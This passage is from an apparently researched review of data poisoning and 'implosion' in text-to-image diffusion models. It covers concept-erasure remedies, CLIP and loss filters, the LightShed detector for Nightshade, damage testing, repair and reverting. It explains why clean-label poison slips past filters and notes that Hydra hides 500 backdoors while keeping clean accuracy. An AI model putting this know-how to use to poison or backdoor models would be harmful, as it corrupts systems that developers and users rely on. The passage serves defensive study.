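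Replay addresses forgetting by training on other concepts during each change. LACU, the method from George and colleagues, finds concepts that the model treats much like the one it is about to erase, then trains the new model to match the previous model's predictions for them. It also uses some general prompts and a penalty on weight changes. In a test of its parts, the full method had an accuracy of 87% on unrelated concepts and 74% on related ones after ten erasures. These figures were 85% and 61% without the penalty, and 78% and 39% without replay. Limiting weight changes helped, but training the model to preserve its behaviour helped more, especially for related concepts.

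Replay can badly degrade a model if the replayed images are poor. When Smith and colleagues had the model generate its own training images of earlier faces, small artefacts appeared early and grew as later rounds trained on them. The distance reached 17.34, nearly twice that of any method in the table of face results. This failure resembles model collapse more than implosion.

Lee and colleagues' gradient projection removes the part of each weight change that would alter the keys and values of related concepts. In George and colleagues' test, adding it to Concept Ablation raised accuracy on unrelated concepts after ten erasures from 34% to 71%. After 100 celebrity erasures, however, it did much worse than Concept Ablation alone. Wu and colleagues trained it for 2,000 steps per request, compared with 100 for Concept Ablation, though with a lower base learning rate. The extra training may have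 done more damage than the projection prevented.

CEASE adds two constraints to SPEED. One keeps the output for the shared substitute, "person", unchanged, and the other makes new edits move outputs at right angles to the main directions of earlier edits. After edits to 100 celebrities, the first constraint alone raised the COCO CLIP score from 22.1 to 26.2, the same score as with both constraints, while the second alone raised it to 25.5. Much of SPEED's damage in this test therefore came from edits that repeatedly disturbed the same substitute, which can happen without contradictory captions.

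Developers can also avoid a long chain of changes. Lee and colleagues erased each concept separately from the original model, kept the largest weight changes from each copy and averaged them. Of their general remedies, this gave the best overall retention, and on SDXL it did better than gradient projection. Unlike joint erasure, it doesn't require retraining on every earlier request, which takes more computation as requests accumulate. But averaging weakens each erasure. Concepts vanish only past a tipping point, so an erasure that is slightly too weak may not work at all.

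## Detecting, repairing and preventing the damage

Protected directions, orthogonal adapters and replay all assume that developers know which concepts they are changing. Developers who train on scraped pictures usually don't know which pictures someone has altered or which words the alterations target, so their first chance to prevent implosion is to remove poisoned samples before training.

### Filtering out pairs that look wrong

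Developers often discard scraped image-caption pairs with low CLIP scores, which should catch most visibly mislabelled pictures. On the distance scale that Ding and colleagues use for alignment difficulty (AD), clean pairs average 0.51, and their results imply averages of about 0.98 for dirty-label samples and 0.59 for clean-label ones. Clean-label poison is therefore much harder to catch.

When this filter was tested on clean-label poison, a cutoff that removed the worst-matching half of the poisoned samples also removed 21% of the benign ones. The most heavily poisoned dataset in the study had 20,000 poisoned samples and 30,000 benign ones. This cutoff would leave 10,000 poisoned and 23,700 benign samples, lowering the poison share only from 40% to about 30%. Models trained with poison shares of 20% and 40% had accuracies of 0.62 and 0.566, so filtering would probably raise accuracy by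 only a few percentage points.

When poisoned pairs are rarer, the same cutoff removes more good pairs for each poisoned one, about 420 if one pair in a thousand is poisoned.

Another filter removes samples with an unusually high training loss, meaning that the model predicts their noise badly. Ding and colleagues estimate which samples these are by giving each one its own alignment difficulty:

$$AD(x,y) = \alpha D_{\text{img:txt}}(x,y) + (1-\alpha)D_s(x,y).$$

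The CLIP filter already uses the first distance. The second, $D_s$, measures how badly the sample fits the structure of the rest of the data. Its distribution was almost identical for poisoned and benign samples, so Ding and colleagues conclude that filtering by loss wouldn't work either.

This argument is indirect, because it uses CLIP embeddings instead of the diffusion model's loss. Clean-label poison targets the model's image encoder, so the loss might separate the samples better. But Shan and colleagues had already tried both filters on Nightshade, and neither gave much protection.

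### Looking for traces of the tool

Looking for the alterations themselves works far better. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used publicly available protection tools to make poisoned images, then built a detector from the patterns the tools left behind. It identified 99.98% of Nightshade images and didn't wrongly flag any clean ones. A single detector can recognise several tools, including Glaze, which the Nightshade team built to stop models copying an artist's style.

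Such patterns are probably learnable because Nightshade alters every picture in much the same way, shifting it towards a generated picture of the target concept, as *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes.

At that detection rate, LightShed would miss about four of the 20,000 poisoned samples in Ding and colleagues' largest dataset. The number of clean images it would wrongly flag at full scale is harder to estimate. An error rate of 0.01% would affect 60,000 images in a dataset of 600 million, and only a very large test could rule out a rate that low.

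The detector also needs examples of the tool's output, so it might miss poison made with a private or substantially changed method. Dirty-label poison has no altered pixels to detect, so a developer would also need a CLIP filter, which should catch much of it.

### Testing a model for general damage

Developers who test only the concepts they changed can mistake implosion for success. For example, an erasure test checks whether an artist's style has disappeared, so a model that produces only noise passes it. Developers who train models on scraped data may not know which concepts to check.

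FID can miss realistic pictures of the wrong things, but it sometimes reveals damage. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* reports that, in experiments with hateful memes, poisoning shifted FID and also affected untargeted prompts. The paper points out that a service's owner might notice these side effects and decide not to deploy the model.

A direct test is to generate images of many untouched concepts. After an edit, these should include concepts that were not on the preserve list, since the method may protect listed words much better than the rest of the vocabulary. Ding and colleagues generated five images for each of 1,000 nouns. When accuracy is near 90%, a sample of that size has a standard error of only about one percentage point, even if the five images for a noun always succeed or fail together, so a drop of four points would stand out. With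 100 nouns the standard error is three points, and the same drop could easily be chance.

The test needs to score both how well images match their prompts and how they look, because poisoned models can fail mainly on one or the other. Judged by aesthetic score alone, a model can even seem to be recovering. When Ding and colleagues trained models from scratch, the share of images with a passing aesthetic score rose from 69% with 100 poisoned concepts to 77% with 500, while accuracy fell from 64% to 52%.

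Attention maps can help explain a bad result. A map that clearly shows the wrong object suggests a false association, which may affect only a few words, while scattered maps for many unrelated words suggest general damage. Using the same random seed for the original and the changed model makes the maps easier to compare.

For routine monitoring, developers would need to turn the attention maps into numbers, such as how widely attention spreads or how similar the maps are for two objects in one prompt. Nobody has established a cutoff for implosion, and ordinary erasure can also scatter attention, so the maps are better for diagnosing damage than as the only way to detect it.

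Developers should compare each new version with the original model as well as with the previous version. If a model loses one percentage point with each of 20 edits, every step may look harmless, but the total loss of 20 points is serious.

A model can pass all these tests and still be unsafe. Wang and colleagues' Hydra method added 500 backdoors while keeping clean accuracy within three points of the undamaged model's. Tests for general damage can detect implosion, but finding backdoors requires other methods.

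### Repairing an imploded model with clean data

The obvious way to repair an imploded model is to continue training it on correctly captioned images. Ding and colleagues tried this with the Stable Diffusion 1.5 model that they had imploded with clean-label poison for 500 concepts. The last column shows how much of the gap to the benign model each repair closed.

| Benign pairs used for repair | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, untouched | Accuracy, poisoned | Gap closed |
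|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.566 | 0.548 | 0.584 | – |
| 5,000 | 0.660 | 0.652 | 0.668 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.712 | 41% |
| 20,000 | 0.715 | 0.734 | 0.696 | 45% |
| 30,000 | 0.733 | 0.718 | 0.748 | 50% |
| Benign model | 0.90 | 0.90 | – | – |

The first 10,000 pairs closed 41% of the gap, and the next 20,000 closed only another 9%. After 30,000 pairs, the model was about as accurate as one that Ding and colleagues poisoned with 100 clean-label concepts (0.726). They report only accuracy for these repairs, so we don't know whether the images also looked better.

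Poisoned and untouched concepts recovered by similar amounts. Some of the differences between them are probably noise, since untouched concepts got slightly worse between 20,000 and 30,000 pairs while poisoned ones improved. The similar recovery suggests the clean data repaired something general rather than correcting 500 false associations one by one.

A full repair could take millions of training pairs. Between 5,000 and 30,000 pairs, each doubling of the number of pairs raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points, but from 10,000 onwards the gain was only about 2. At these rates, reaching an accuracy of 0.90 would take between 2 million and 11 million pairs. This is a rough extrapolation from four results, and a different learning rate or longer training on the same pairs might work better.

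Ding and colleagues expected repair to be harder than poisoning because an imploded model starts with tangled associations between words and images. The results are consistent with this, but they don't show what makes recovery slow.

### Going back to an earlier version

Ding and colleagues recommend reverting to the latest benign version of the model, which worked better in their experiment than repairing the imploded one. Fine-tuning the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 benign pairs gave an accuracy of 0.90, while fine-tuning the imploded model on 30,000 pairs raised its accuracy only to 0.733.

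Reverting also discards everything useful the model learned after that version. The loss is small if the developer saves versions often and can quickly repeat the last round of training. It is much larger if months of training followed the saved version, and a developer who trained from scratch on poisoned data may have no benign version to revert to.

A developer who goes back to a saved version of the model has to know which one is unpoisoned. Testing every saved version on concepts the poison didn't target would show when general damage began, but the poison may have corrupted a few individual concepts earlier. Repeating the training without removing the poisoned data would cause the same damage.

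Changes made by editing can be easier to undo. Removing an adapter restores the original model if the adapter is still in a separate file, and subtracting a stored weight change reverses a closed-form edit. If someone merges many changes and shares only the result, other users can't separate the changes without the original weights. Those users may also have built adapters on the damaged model, and these adapters might not work properly with the restored one.

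### No known implosion in a deployed model

There is no publicly known case of poisoned data imploding a deployed image generator. The security researcher Florian Tramèr considered data poisoning still largely an academic exercise, tested mostly on small models in laboratories, according to an undated Tech Monitor article. Nightshade was one of the first chances to see it used outside the laboratory. People had downloaded the tool more than 2 million times by March 2025, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), but the article doesn't identify any deployed model that Nightshade had damaged.

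This is only weak evidence that large models are safe. Companies have little reason to publicise failed training runs, and they would probably notice an imploded model before releasing it, though they could more easily miss a few corrupted concepts.

The amount of poison needed may also explain the lack of cases. Ben Zhao, who co-leads the Nightshade team, said attackers would need thousands of poisoned samples to do real damage to larger models, according to AIPressRoom's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*. Implosion could take far more. Shan and colleagues badly damaged a model they had trained from scratch by poisoning just under 5% of its data. The same share of a 600-million-image dataset would be about 30 million images, or 15 for every download of Nightshade, and all of them would have to get past the filters.

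But if the share of poisoned pictures matters mainly in the latest round of training, smaller developers could be at greater risk. In a fine-tuning set of 50,000 scraped pairs, only 4,000 poisoned pictures would make up 8%. At that share, clean-label poison lowered the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.90 to 0.726.

Even if a deployed model got worse, outsiders would struggle to prove that particular images were responsible. *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* (Wright, 2026) reports on research at MIT that found it impossible to draw a direct causal link between a particular artwork and a diffusion model's output. That research wasn't about poisoned images, but tracing damage that builds up from thousands of images is unlikely to be easier.

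### Does Nightshade protect artists?

Nightshade's developers can achieve their aim without imploding a model. In a podcast from the University of Chicago, Zhao said the tool was meant to give "a little bit of teeth to copyright". MediaNama (2024) quotes the team as saying its goal is to "increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", not to break models. The team argues that AI companies can ignore opt-out lists without consequences. If cleaning scraped data became expensive enough, companies might prefer to license artists' work.

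Shan and colleagues found that poison made with one generator still worked on others, though somewhat less reliably. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 also share an image encoder, so an alteration aimed at that encoder should affect both. Sam (2024) is therefore too pessimistic about existing models in *Why those "training data poisoning" gimmicks don't really work*, which argues that changes invisible to people exploit accidental quirks of one model that another model is very unlikely to share.

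The argument is more plausible for future models with new encoders. Two computer scientists make related points in Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*. Micah Goldblum says that changes to future models could make such tools obsolete, and Gautam Kamath says the tools are "not future-proof". Nightshade's developers have given a similar warning.

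LightShed is a more immediate problem for artists because it can remove Nightshade's alterations as well as detect them, which lets a developer train on the pictures anyway. If developers used it only to discard altered pictures, Nightshade would work as an opt-out that they had a reason to respect. With removal, a developer mainly has to run the detector, while an artist may spend hours processing one image and can't protect work that is already in a dataset.

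TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) describes the existing tools as offering "only a false sense of protection". The researchers told the University of Cambridge that they had published the weakness to encourage better tools and hoped to work with artists on them. Zhao, Zheng and Kamath agree that protecting artists in the long term will also require clearer copyright law.
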